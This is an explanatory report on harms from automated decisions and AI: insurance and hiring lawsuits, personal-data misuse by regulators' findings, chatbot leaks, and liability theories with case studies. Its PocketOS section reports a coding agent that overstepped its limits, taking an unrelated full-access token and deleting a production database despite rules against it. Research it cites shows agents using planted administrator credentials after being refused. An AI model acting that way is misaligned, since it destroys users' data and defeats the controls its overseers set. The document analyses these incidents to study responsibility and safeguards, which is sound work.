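| The AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict and its members' names | Internal investigations of other algorithms |

The order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That fits the plaintiffs' account, but naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures as well as its software. The timing alone therefore can't show which of them caused the increase, though the internal documents from before and after 2019 might.

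By the autumn of 2026, the case had not gone to trial, and the court had made no finding on what happened. In August the two sides were arguing over the plaintiffs' claim that they overpaid for insurance. The plaintiffs say in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that their premiums were supposed to pay for decisions by medical staff. UnitedHealth wanted to defend itself with the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) for 1 September records that the court let the company add this defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts.

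### Why the 90% figure is not an error rate

The best-known figure from the lawsuit, a 90% error rate for nH Predict, is an allegation. The plaintiffs state "upon information and belief" that more than 90% of appealed refusals are reversed, and infer from this that the tool is usually wrong. They also claim that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but the study they cite covered a different kind of insurance, the plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces.

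People who appeal refusals are a self-selected sample. A patient whose doctor strongly objects to a refusal is more likely to appeal than one whose doctor partly agrees with it, so appealed refusals are probably wrong more often than the rest. But the sickest patients may have the strongest cases and the least energy to pursue them, which would have the opposite effect.

Better figures exist for prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides before care begins whether to cover it. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, reports federal findings on requests for skilled nursing facilities. Patients appealed 18% of the refusals, and 95% of those appeals succeeded. For every 1,000 refusals, that is 180 appeals and 171 reversals. Nobody reviewed the other 820, so the appeals alone show only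 that the share of wrong refusals was between 17.1% (if all 820 were correct) and 99.1% (if all 820 were mistaken).

A reversal also doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong. KFF points out that an insurer may give in because losing before an independent reviewer can lower its plan's quality rating. A doctor may also have sent better records with the appeal. Patients appealed 11.5% of refusals across all types of care in 2024 and won 80.7% of those appeals, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. Insurers across the industry thus had high reversal rates, whichever software they used.

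Even a correct figure for refusals would not be the tool's error rate, which must also count its predictions for patients whose care the insurer kept funding. For a 2022 report on prior authorisation, the inspector general of the US health department avoided the selection problem by having doctors re-examine a random sample of refusals. The doctors found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That figure covers many kinds of care at the largest insurers in 2019, so it can't be applied to nH Predict either, but it shows how far a random sample can differ from a sample of appeals.

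### Workday and the employers that use it

UnitedHealth owns the company that makes its tool, but in hiring, the employer and the software company are usually separate, and a rejected applicant may not know which to sue. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company, Workday. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its recruitment platform and got none of them. He alleges that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its customers control their own hiring.

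US employment law mainly covers employers and employment agencies. Workday was not the employer, and the court agreed that it was not an employment agency either, because it did not recruit candidates for employers. But the judge accepted that Workday could be an "agent" of the employers, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains. The employers had plausibly handed over to Workday their traditional task of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. Under the July 2024 ruling, a vendor can be directly liable if its software does the employer's job. The ruling did not establish that Workday's software does this, because at that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true.

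On 16 May 2025 the court let the age claim go forward for applicants aged 40 and over across the country. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the legal test for this preliminary certification a "low bar". Mobley met it by alleging that Workday had a common policy of using AI recommendations to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. Workday objected that it might have to notify "hundreds of millions" of people, according to the legal blog Labor and Employment Law Insights.

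Workday then argued in January 2026 that the federal law on age discrimination protects employees but not job applicants from disparate impact, as two federal appeals courts have held, HR Dive reports. The order that followed on 6 March changed little, according to the employment lawyer Heather Bussing in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. In June the court ruled that Workday must also face claims under California's anti-discrimination law, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The company's headquarters in the state gave those claims a sufficient basis, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

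Mobley's rejections alone can't show whether the software is biased. If an applicant had a 5% chance of an interview with each of 100 employers who decided independently, the chance of getting none would be 0.6%, so 100 rejections would suggest a common cause. With a 1% chance each time, the chance of getting none would be 37%, so the rejections could easily be due to chance. A common cause could also be lawful, such as a missing qualification. Telling these possibilities apart requires comparing how the software treated large numbers of similarly qualified applicants of different ages, and Workday and its customers have those data.

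### Internal documents and missing cases

Projected savings, staff targets and the minutes of an oversight board can show whether managers knew about a problem and what they rewarded. In the UnitedHealth case, the court has given the plaintiffs access to these management records but not to the tool's data and code, so they may learn a lot about the pressure on staff but little about the quality of the predictions. Outsiders may learn less, because companies often hand over documents under confidentiality orders and many cases settle before anyone has established the facts.

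Lawsuits can't show how common a failure is. Potter notes that Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar class action, and that Cigna is defending a case over a different system. Cases against three large insurers suggest that the complaint isn't confined to one company, but they don't show what share of refusals was wrong. The Austrian case exists only because one customer spent years in court over a phone contract for €10 a month, which few people would do.

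The number of cases also depends on which claims the law allows. Regulation B no longer covers disparate impact, so US courts may well see fewer discrimination cases about credit models, even if lenders go on refusing the same people.

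## Records of personal data misuse

Applicants need to see a company's data to find out why it refused them. Those data are also records about them and many other people, and the company can misuse the records even if all its decisions are correct. Most evidence of misuse comes from privacy regulators, security researchers and companies' statements after a leak.

### Four principles and five routes

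The GDPR covers personal data, meaning any information about a person whom someone could identify. Four of its principles matter most here:

- Lawful basis: an organisation needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data, such as consent, a contract with the person or a public task.
- Purpose limitation: it may not collect data for one purpose and reuse them for an incompatible one.
- Minimisation: it may use only the data that the purpose requires.
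- Security: it must protect the data against loss and unauthorised access.

Suppose a customer mentions a divorce while asking Larkfield's assistant to postpone a payment. Larkfield's contract with the customer gives it a lawful basis for using the message to answer the request. Using the mention of the divorce in the credit model would breach the principle of purpose limitation. Letting the assistant open the customer's entire loan file to answer a question about opening hours would breach the minimisation principle, and keeping the chats in an unprotected database would breach the security principle.

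Personal data go astray by five main routes:

| Route | Main cause |
|---|---|
| An organisation reuses data for a new purpose | The organisation |
| A model reproduces training data in its answers | The model, and the provider's choice of training data |
| Staff paste records into outside tools | The organisation |
| A product stores conversations insecurely or makes them public | The product's settings |
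| An assistant can open more files than its task needs | The product's settings, and the organisation that grants access |

Only the second route depends on how a language model works.

### Nationality data in the Dutch benefits affair

In the childcare benefits affair, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded money back from them. The authority takes applicants' nationality from the population register and may use it only when its public task requires it. A Dutch citizen's second nationality is irrelevant to a claim for childcare benefit. According to the Dutch technology magazine Computable, the authority should have erased data on dual nationality in January 2014 but kept and used the data for years.

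In November 2021 the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2021), decided to fine the tax authority €2.75 million. A minister's letter in Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications, explains that the regulator raised two of the three fines because the processing was discriminatory, and also cites the "large number" of citizens affected. IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports that the regulator's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, called the case an example of how unlawful processing with an algorithm had violated the right to non-discrimination.

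The authority had no right to use the nationality data, however well they predicted fraud, so testing the algorithm's accuracy would not have revealed the violation. The data may have been accurate, and the violation did not require a security breach.

The regulator found a wider problem in a separate case about FSV, the tax authority's register of suspected fraud. Between 2013 and 2020 the register held information on at least 244,273 people and 30,000 businesses, including health and criminal records. Staff consulted it when they built risk models. The fine in this case was €3.7 million. The regulator blamed years of negligence by the tax authority, the ministry's senior officials and the minister.

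The regulator continued to scrutinise the tax authority after the fines. In August 2025 it asked the authority for a plan to test its automated selection tools, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025). In March 2026 the regulator was still reassessing how the authority organises privacy, under what the regulator calls intensified supervision.

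Several technology companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents and similar tools would read, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026). The Commission, Ireland's privacy regulator, told the companies that this would break the GDPR, and they promised not to do it. The statement, published on 4 December, doesn't name them. The Commission points out that people who write to someone with such an agent probably don't know that the agent can read their messages, so they have no opportunity to object.

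### ChatGPT's training data

Regulators in Italy and Canada have examined how OpenAI collected the text it used to train ChatGPT. The Italian case began after press reports about a bug in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023, according to *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) from Garante Privacy, Italy's data protection authority. The Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, then suspended the ban in April after the company offered to cooperate.

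In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It said OpenAI had failed to report the March 2023 data breach to it and had not shown that it had identified a legal basis for processing personal data before it started training. The Garante also objected to OpenAI's privacy policy, its lack of age checks, and its failure to run an information campaign that the Garante had ordered. OpenAI disputed all of these charges and the size of the fine.

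On 18 March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the Garante's decision against OpenAI without examining any of the charges (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR, a company that operates across the EU normally deals with one lead authority, in the country of its main European establishment. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that establishment on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings and more than eight months before the fine.

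The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before that date. The court disagreed, holding that a pending case must move to the new lead authority if nobody has made a final decision, and that competence can't depend on whether a violation was continuing or complete. The annulled fine is therefore no longer evidence that OpenAI broke the law, but the annulment isn't a finding that OpenAI complied with it.

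The Canadian case is stronger because four regulators, one federal and three provincial, decided it on the substance. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) sets out their findings on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind the early ChatGPT. More than 99% of the text for the first stage of training came from publicly accessible websites. These included social media and discussion forums, where people write about their health and politics, and sometimes about other people, including children.

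The regulators accepted that developing ChatGPT was a legitimate purpose but found that OpenAI had "indiscriminately collected" far more personal information about millions of people in Canada than it needed. The federal, British Columbia and Alberta offices also found that OpenAI had no valid consent, because people posting on forums at the time would not have expected a company to train a model on their posts.

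The regulators considered it proportionate for OpenAI to train on users' conversations with ChatGPT, partly because the company filtered out some personal details first. But the same three offices concluded that OpenAI should have asked users for express consent.

OpenAI acknowledged that the models would sometimes disclose personal information in their answers. It had trained them to refuse requests for private details, but its categories of private information were narrower than those in Canadian law, which also protects opinions and rumours about a person. OpenAI also released ChatGPT without measuring how accurate its statements about individuals were.

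OpenAI generally disagreed with the findings, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). The company argued that people had given implied consent and that it collected personal information only incidentally. It also said that removing all such information is neither feasible nor desirable, because a model has to learn how names and similar details fit into sentences.

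Even so, OpenAI introduced a filter that masks names, phone numbers and other personal details before training, and promised clearer notices and quarterly reports. The filter should help, but outsiders can't easily tell how much. The investigators did not test OpenAI's newer models, and OpenAI refused to let them examine its systems, citing security and confidentiality.

The outcome depended on the law each office applies. The federal commissioner, who can only make recommendations, considered the case conditionally resolved. British Columbia and Alberta considered it unresolved because OpenAI has not obtained, and cannot obtain, the consent their laws require for the scraped data. Quebec considered some issues conditionally resolved, but not consent or retention.

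### Why a trained model is hard to correct

If a customer asks Larkfield to delete a conversation, an engineer can find the entry in a database and erase it, then make sure that it also disappears from the backups. A trained model has no such entry. It consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts in small steps. In simplified form, one step is

new weights = old weights − η · g(text, old weights)

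Here g gives a number for each weight showing how changing that weight would affect the model's error on a piece of text, and η sets the step size. One person's blog post slightly changes a huge number of weights, and millions of other texts change the same ones.

Even if a provider recorded the training step that came from the blog post, subtracting it later would not remove all of the post's influence. Each step depends on the current weights as well as the text, and every step after the post started from weights it had already altered. Other websites may also have quoted the post. The sure method is to remove every copy from the training data and retrain from a point before the model first processed any of them, but providers don't want to do that for each request when a model took months to train.

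OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that "untraining" a model is not currently feasible. Instead, it puts the person's details on a blocklist, which stops them from appearing in ChatGPT's answers, and filters them out of future training runs. The blocklist leaves the model's weights unchanged and requires OpenAI to keep a record of the details that the person wanted removed.

OpenAI blocks information about a person only if it can verify that the information relates uniquely to the person who asks. Someone with a common name, such as John Smith, may therefore be unable to get a false statement blocked. Blocking can also remove too much. OpenAI says it can now block single details about a public figure without suppressing everything else about them.

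OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, and the federal commissioner considered that this ended the overbroad use of personal information to train ChatGPT. But OpenAI keeps some retired training datasets as a historical benchmark, so retiring a model doesn't delete its training data. A deployer such as Larkfield has more control before training than after it, so its contract should state whether the vendor may train on customers' chats at all.

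### Staff who paste records into public tools

An organisation can also lose control of personal data without planning any new use for them. On 1 December 2026 the Danish regulator, Datatilsynet, reported that public bodies and companies had notified it of many breaches in which employees pasted or uploaded citizens' data into publicly available AI tools. Some employees used forbidden tools, and others used permitted tools for data that the rules excluded (Datatilsynet, *Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI*, 2026).

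Most of these organisations had written guidelines and had tried to make staff aware of them. The regulator concluded that guidelines alone are often not enough. It wants organisations that handle a lot of personal data to add technical barriers where possible, log how staff use AI and carry out spot checks. The regulator also investigated the municipality of Kerteminde after press reports. Kerteminde had already limited general access on its computers to one AI tool and banned personal data from it. The regulator closed the case without further action, but still stressed that suitable safeguards were needed, including technical ones where necessary.

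The reports can't show how common it is for employees to paste personal records into a model, because an organisation that never checks has nothing to report. Employees do this because it saves them time. The model clearly isn't the cause, since it would process anonymous text equally well. A ban is therefore likely to work better if the employer also offers an approved tool that can do the job.

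### Shared conversations in search results

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok let users share a conversation by creating a web page that anyone with the link can open. In summer 2025, some of those pages appeared in Google search results. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a search by the magazine Fast Company found nearly 4,500 ChatGPT conversations. *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026) puts the total at almost 100,000. The first figure covers only what one search found, so it was likely to be too low. Both figures count conversations rather than people, and one user can share many conversations.

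Users had to select a chat to share and then tick a box before search engines could find it. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, called the feature a "short-lived experiment", according to Malwarebytes' *OpenAI kills “short-lived experiment” where ChatGPT chats could be found on Google* (2025). OpenAI removed the feature because people could too easily turn it on by accident, and began working to get the pages out of search results.

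The same thing happened to Claude in July 2026. Nolan reports that some conversations contained names, addresses and cryptocurrency wallet keys. Anthropic replied that chats are private unless users share them, that it does not give search engines a list of links, and that nobody can guess a link. According to Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026), Anthropic added that a search engine can find a chat only after someone posts the link where the engine can see it, such as on a forum.

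Users did choose to share these conversations, as Anthropic says, but someone who sends a link to a colleague hasn't necessarily agreed to appear in Google. TechSpot notes that Claude's "anyone with the link" message gave no clear warning of this. A website can tell search engines not to list a page, so changing the product's settings would fix the problem. The pages soon stopped appearing in the search that had revealed them, although many of the links still worked.

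In *Chatbot Confessions*, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026) collected 100,342 shared conversations from ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini. Their automated detector found private or sensitive data in 8% of them. Of these, about half contained details that identify the user, 40% a location, 3% health data, and 3% access tokens or similar credentials. In longer conversations, 60% of the disclosures came in the last quarter of the conversation, possibly because people become less careful as they go on. People presumably avoid sharing their most private conversations, so the rate among all chats could well be higher.

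### Weak passwords and broad access

Some of the largest exposures involved ordinary security mistakes. More than 90% of McDonald's franchisees recruit through McHire, a website where applicants talk to a chatbot called Olivia, according to Computing's *McDonald’s AI hiring bot exposed 64 million applicants’ details*. The chatbot, built by Paradox.ai, collects contact details and gives personality tests. In June 2025, security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry got into the system with the password "123456". The password belonged to a test account unused since 2019, according to Claremont Graduate University's *IDOR Case Study* (2025).

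Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the password exposed 64 million records with applicants' names, email addresses and phone numbers. The number of people affected may be smaller, because some will have applied more than once. Paradox.ai acknowledged the findings and called the lapse an isolated incident that didn't affect its other customers. Krebs on Security questions how isolated it was, citing recent security breaches involving the company's employees in Vietnam. The researchers showed that outsiders could reach the records, but not that criminals had done so.

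Enterprise Security Tech's *AI Chat App Leak Exposes Hundreds of Millions of Private Conversations* reports that a similar mistake exposed about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of Chat & Ask AI, a popular chatbot app. The developer, Codeway, had set up its database incorrectly and reportedly fixed the error within hours of a researcher's warning in January 2026. Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* reports that the same researcher tested 200 other iPhone apps and found the flaw in 103. A better language model would not have prevented these database errors, but leaks from chatbots are more serious because people tell them things they would never enter in a form.

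A company's AI assistant can also read data that the company meant to keep from it. In January 2026 Microsoft discovered that its 365 Copilot assistant was summarising emails labelled confidential, despite rules that should have blocked it. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that the fault affected users' Sent and Draft folders. According to Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*, Microsoft said nobody had gained access to information they weren't already allowed to see, and it changed the configuration worldwide.

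If that is correct, the bug did much less harm than a public leak. It still overrode a decision by Microsoft's customers about what the assistant should process. Limiting the assistant's permissions is safer than relying on labels, and it also reduces what a prompt injection can extract. For Larkfield, that means giving the assistant the customer's balance and payment dates but not the documents from the original loan application.

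## Case reports on who answers for the harm

Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies supplied parts of a system and the model itself selected the harmful step than when someone failed to change a weak password. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed competing answers to who should be responsible, and detailed case reports show how well those answers work in practice.

### Theories of responsibility

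*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to act differently. This makes responsibility clear for ordinary machines. If someone burns the house down while using a candle normally, the user is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible because no user could expect that.

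Machines that learn while in use don't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings after delivery. He argues that nobody has enough control over such actions to be responsible for them, and calls this the responsibility gap. In his view, society must either stop using these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face the gap.

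But a manufacturer that can't predict which errors a system will make may still know that some will occur. It can test the system, limit what it can do and warn its users. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without proper warnings. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* goes further, arguing that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a responsibility gap and that such a gap isn't necessarily a problem. Many legal systems also separate payment from blame by making employers pay for harm their staff cause at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong.

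The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in 1980. When many people contribute to a harmful result, each may have done or known too little to deserve the blame. The problem doesn't require a machine that learns. At Larkfield, one employee writes the help pages, another approves the assistant's instructions and a vendor picks the model, but nobody decides to mislead a borrower.

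Sometimes one person gets too much of the blame instead. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such people to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The nearest human operator of a highly automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology. Memex's *Moral crumple zones* lists some of her examples: the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France plane and the safety driver in an Uber self-driving car. A loan officer who signs a model's refusals is in a similar position, especially since automation bias makes the officer likely to follow the model.

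Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, argues that faulty AI should not excuse a company from liability, and that an AI agent acts for the person or organisation that deploys it. A company is liable for mistakes in summaries its human writers produce and is bound by contracts its human agents sign, so the same should be true when software does the work. Otherwise, companies could escape liability by replacing their staff with AI.

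This gives an injured person somebody to sue. It doesn't settle who should pay in the end, because the deployer may have bought a defective product. The deployer can also be hard to identify when one firm's agent runs another firm's model and acts on a third firm's servers.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that stated the opposite. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, applied for the reduction within a week and exchanged emails with the airline for months. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides still couldn't agree.

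In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. To win, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that the reliance caused a loss.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this argument in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". Later accounts, including Schneier's, attribute the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, but it is Rivers's paraphrase.

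Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers did not have to check one part of it against another. The airline also relied on its contract terms but failed to submit them. Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, and Rivers didn't need to know to decide the case. The decision doesn't mention any firm that may have supplied the chatbot, so Moffatt never had to find out who built it. This supports Schneier's view, at least for what companies tell their customers.

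However, a small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, and an airline that submitted clear contract terms might have done better. Negligence also requires a lack of reasonable care, so a customer might lose if the company had tested its chatbot thoroughly and it still gave one wrong answer. Something like Matthias's responsibility gap would then remain.

### Google's AI summaries

On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich ruled on false statements in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that an overview had wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams under changing names. The court granted an interim injunction, a provisional order to stop, not an award of damages.

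German courts have long treated search engines as indirect contributors to what other people's websites publish, so a search engine is liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The Munich court instead held Google directly liable, because an overview rewrites its sources into a new text and can make claims that none of them contains. The court said that protecting ordinary search engines is justified because the internet would be unusable without them, but that nobody needs the summaries in the same way. It also rejected the argument that users should check the answers themselves.

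Google announced on 12 June that it would appeal the ruling, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). The company says the case concerns only "specific and narrow errors". The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* (2026) reports that a Berlin court, ruling in a different context in early June, reached the opposite conclusion and treated overviews as another form of search result. Vetrugno cites decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm as signs that German courts are converging on direct liability, but the Berlin ruling shows they don't all agree. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could settle part of the question.

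Schneier cites tests in which about 10% of overviews contained mistakes. At five trillion searches a year, he calculates, that would be 16,000 wrong summaries every second. The calculation assumes that every search produces an overview, so the real number is lower. Still, Google can expect a great many errors even though it can't predict any particular one, and Matthias's argument is weakest in that situation. Google also developed the system, runs it and publishes the results, so there is no need to work out which of several companies was responsible.

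### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, which sells booking software to car rental businesses, lost its production database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database. Four companies were involved. PocketOS was the deployer, Cursor supplied the coding agent, Anthropic provided the model behind it (Claude Opus 4.6), and Railway hosted the data. PocketOS's founder gave the fullest account, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway's version comes from Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Together they give this sequence:

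1. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, and ran into a problem with login credentials.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, and looked for an access token, which works like a password for software.
3. It found a token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created this token to manage web domains, but it gave access to the whole Railway account.
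4. The agent used the token to send Railway a single delete command. By its own later account, it had guessed that the command would affect only staging, but the volume held the production data.
5. Railway's programming interface (API) carried out the command at once. A customer who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it.
6. The volume's backups became unavailable too, and the newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old.

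The deletion took nine seconds. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored the old backup and began rebuilding newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway, which also keeps off-site copies in case of disasters, had recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

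Crane blamed Cursor for advertising safeguards that failed. He blamed Railway even more, for issuing tokens with unrestricted access, allowing deletion without confirmation and storing backups with the original data. Abdelwahab stressed that nobody had told the agent to delete a database, but admitted that Railway had made it too easy to create a token with more access than the work required. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to its API. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

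The two accounts conflict on whether PocketOS could have used a token with narrower access. Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab writes that customers could limit a token to one project or environment, but that the set-up process didn't make this option obvious. The answer affects whether PocketOS made an avoidable mistake.

Crane also published what he calls the agent's confession, in which the agent lists the rules it broke. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible account whether or not it matches what led to the action.

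Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost production data through the same API command. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, describes how the customer deleted the wrong one of two volumes. A Railway employee replied that the API deletes immediately, bypassing the 48-hour safeguard. The post mentions no AI agent, so a person can apparently cause the same loss.

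### Which single change would have helped

Several changes would each have prevented PocketOS's loss or made it much smaller:

| Change | Who could have made it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent can't run a destructive command without approval | Cursor | No deletion unless a person approved it |
| Model reliably stops and asks | Anthropic | No deletion unless a person approved it |
| No all-powerful token in files the agent can read | PocketOS | The agent can't delete the volume |
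| Tokens limited to their purpose by default | Railway | Railway's system refuses the command |
| 48-hour delay on API deletions | Railway | PocketOS can undo the deletion |
| Recent backup stored elsewhere | PocketOS | PocketOS loses hours of data, not months |

The delay was probably the easiest change to make. Railway already had it on its website and added it to the API within days, which protected all its other customers. But PocketOS could have kept a separate backup without waiting for any supplier to act. Better instructions to the agent would have been the least reliable change, since the agent already had rules against destructive actions.

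*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) compares the case with two similar deletions. In all three, instructions did not stop the agent, and the data survived in a layer the agent couldn't reach. The researchers also ran experiments with small language models. Across 4,032 trials with restricted permissions, agents found and used a planted administrator's credential 24 times, mostly after the database had refused a command. This was rare overall, but one model did it in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw the credential.

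In a separate test without any model, backups set up according to the vendors' instructions restored the protected records after every loss on four types of database. Restricted permissions often helped less, because an account that can edit records can usually delete them too. Kaya and colleagues make a database tool, and the models they tested were much smaller than the one at PocketOS.

A case report can't show whether the harm would have happened without the hazard blamed for it. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) therefore rebuilt reported incidents offline in two versions that differed only in that hazard. In one of these incidents, from 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a customer's live database. In the version with the hazard, running the software's tests wiped the live data. Current models wiped it in about half of their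 runs of that version, and in none of the 15 runs where the tests used a temporary database.

Across 108 reconstructions, five models repeated the reported mistake in 18 to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of runs without it. The hazard was nearly always necessary for the harm, but the models avoided the mistake most of the time even when the hazard was present. Both the company that leaves a hazard in place and the company that trains the model can therefore reduce the risk. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence lowered the rate of harm for all five models, but most of the harm still occurred when the models received a note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard.

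People can also blame an AI for their own mistakes. Wang and colleagues checked a headline claiming that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster investigated and attributed the loss to human error. The researchers corrected 76 of the 253 incident records they collected, usually a number, a date or a model's name, so early reports need checking before anyone assigns responsibility.

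### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that a government can lose track of responsibility even when a system uses automated arithmetic rather than machine learning. The scheme divided a person's income over a longer period evenly across fortnights and treated the result as what the person had actually earned in each one. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (Iyer, 2026) reports that the scheme raised about 1.76 billion Australian dollars in unlawful debts.

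Suppose someone earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and lawfully received benefits for the second half. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, that income is $1,000 per fortnight. The system would count $1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight the person had earned nothing, and would issue a demand for repayment of benefits.

The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. People had to disprove the average, sometimes with payslips that were years old, without the government first establishing what they had earned in a given fortnight. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that debts based on averaging did not fit the existing law. A Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, found in 2023 that officials had gone ahead regardless. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019.

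Anyone who knew the formula could predict its results, so Matthias's argument doesn't apply. The problem of many hands fits better, because knowledge of the flaw and the power to stop the scheme were spread across departments and ministers. Iyer places the failure where one step produced an estimate and the next treated it as a fact. A learned model could cause the same harm if an office treated its fraud score as proof of fraud.

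### Contracts and insurance

The contract between companies usually determines which of them bears a loss. A liability cap sets the most a supplier will pay. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's losses from certain claims, and an exclusion removes liability for some losses.

Suppose Larkfield's assistant gives wrong advice about missed payments, and Larkfield has to pay its borrowers £500,000. If its contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, or £60,000, Larkfield bears at least £440,000 even if the vendor caused the entire error. The vendor may recover nothing from the model's provider if the provider's terms forbid financial advice. Neither contract binds the borrowers, who didn't sign them. In some cases an injured person can also bring a claim directly against the vendor, as the court allowed in the Workday case.

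Insurance can cover some of the rest. An insurer that pays a claim can often take over the customer's right to sue a supplier (subrogation). But Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* that the insurer then faces the same liability cap. They expect insurers to respond to contracts with such caps by charging more or refusing cover.

The insurer also needs to know what happened, and suppliers hold much of that information. A deployer can usually record its own requests, the answers and the agent's actions, but not which safety filters ran on the provider's servers. Leung and colleagues recommend contracts that oblige suppliers to disclose the model version, keep logs, cooperate after an incident and hand over evidence. They also suggest keeping only what is needed to reconstruct a loss, for a limited time and with names replaced by codes, because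 the logs can contain personal data.

They also give PocketOS the lowest possible score for control, because the ban on touching production existed only as an instruction. They propose this scoring system and illustrate it with three cases, but nobody has yet shown that it predicts which claims insurers pay.

### The EU's new product liability rules

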